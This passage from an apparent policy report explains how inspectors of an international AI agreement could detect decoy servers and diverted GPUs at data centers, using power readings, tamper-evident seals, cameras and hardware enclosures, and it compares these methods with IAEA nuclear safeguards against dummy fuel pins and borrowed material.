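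A test of the whole site also allows a check on its electricity use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes comparing a data center's expected power draw with its actual draw to look for undeclared chips, which would raise the reading. The same comparison could reveal dummies, because they would draw less power than real chips. If all 16,000 H100s run at 700 watts each, they draw 11.2 megawatts, and 100 dummy servers would lower the reading by about 0.56 megawatts. Twenty dummy servers would lower it by only 1 percent, which ordinary variation between chips could hide, and a holder could make up any shortfall with heaters.

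### Seals after a test

An operator could still pass inspection at several sites by moving the same genuine chips between them. To prevent this, inspectors could visit the sites on the same day or seal each server after it passes.

A seal has to be hard to copy and impossible to open and close again without leaving a trace, but it doesn't have to be strong. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses metal seals with random scratches on the inside. Staff photograph the scratches before an inspector attaches the seal and compare them with the photograph after the seal comes back, because a replacement seal would have different scratches.

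A server's seal would have to hold the case shut and fix it to the rack. Otherwise the owner could remove the server with the seal intact and bring it back before the next visit. Inspectors would also have to watch each server from the moment it passed its test until they attached the seal. On later visits, they could check the seals and spend most of their time on servers they had not tested before.

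A seal on a fake server would make the fake harder to discover, because later inspectors would see an unbroken seal and not test the server again. Inspectors should therefore open and retest a few sealed servers on each visit, preferably with a test developed after the servers were sealed.

Repairs also break seals. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a site with 16,000 GPUs would replace about 72 a year, and each replacement would need an inspector or a new test. The holder could also report a working chip as broken to get a server opened. The draft treaty suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. The purchases would also remove the best supply of dead chips to use as decoys.

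Cameras can monitor a data center between visits. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another and having it sign its footage with a key stored inside it, because software can now generate a convincing live video of a data center. They also mention a nuclear monitoring system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. With a similar system, a chip holder would have to fool the cameras and the scanners at once.

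Baker and colleagues describe a stronger idea from research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which are devices added to AI hardware to enforce agreed rules. Early versions would put a whole server in a tamper-proof case that blocks prohibited work. A stolen server would still block that work, so a thief would gain little and have less reason to leave a decoy. But if the case were closed around a fake, the real chips would be outside it and its rules would not apply to them. The case would also have to withstand a state laboratory's attempts to break into it, and Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies they discuss.

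### Dummy fuel pins

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with substitutes for decades, and they choose their tests according to how much of an item is missing. The table lists the IAEA's three categories with the closest equivalents for chips.

| IAEA term | What is wrong with the item | Chip equivalent | Test for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross defect | All or most of the material is gone | An empty server case | Switch it on |
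| Partial defect | Some of the material is gone | A server with five real GPUs and three dummies | Time all eight GPUs at once |
| Bias defect | A small fraction of the material is gone | A GPU slightly slower than declared | Hard to tell from normal variation |

Inspectors check many items with quick tests for gross defects and fewer items with slower, more precise measurements. In a data center, they could similarly switch on hundreds of servers, measure how fast a few dozen do arithmetic, and send a handful of chips to a laboratory for X-rays.

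Bias defects matter for nuclear material because small amounts add up. Someone who takes 1 percent from each of 100 containers ends up with a full container's worth. Small fractions of 100 H100s can't be combined into another H100, so chip inspectors can mostly ignore bias defects. They should concentrate on partial defects instead, because a GPU is easy to remove from an otherwise working server.

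Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem with fuel assemblies, which are bundles of long, thin rods called pins, often more than 200 per bundle. Someone could replace some pins with dummies without changing how the bundle looks. Used fuel glows blue under water, and inspectors can examine the glow for signs of missing pins. They can also place a ring of detectors around an assembly, measure its gamma rays from many angles and reconstruct an image of the individual pins.

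Radiation measurements have an advantage over any computing test because the radiation has to come from the object in front of the detector. Chip inspectors have to unplug the network to get the same assurance.

The IAEA also faces "borrowing", in which a state moves material from one facility to another to cover a shortage during an inspection. Inspectors counter it by visiting several facilities at the same time. One kilogram of plutonium can often substitute for another, but each chip has its own identity and possibly its own fingerprint, so inspectors could also tell a borrowed H100 from the missing one.

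The IAEA had good tests for declared sites, but Avellar and Grunewald recall that it missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied so heavily on inspecting facilities. It has since drawn on much broader information about each state, but finding hidden chips that way would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot data centers with about 10,000 H100s or more, but that 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside. The 160 GPUs from 20 diverted servers would need little more space, so inspectors might have a better chance of finding the 20 decoys at the declared site.
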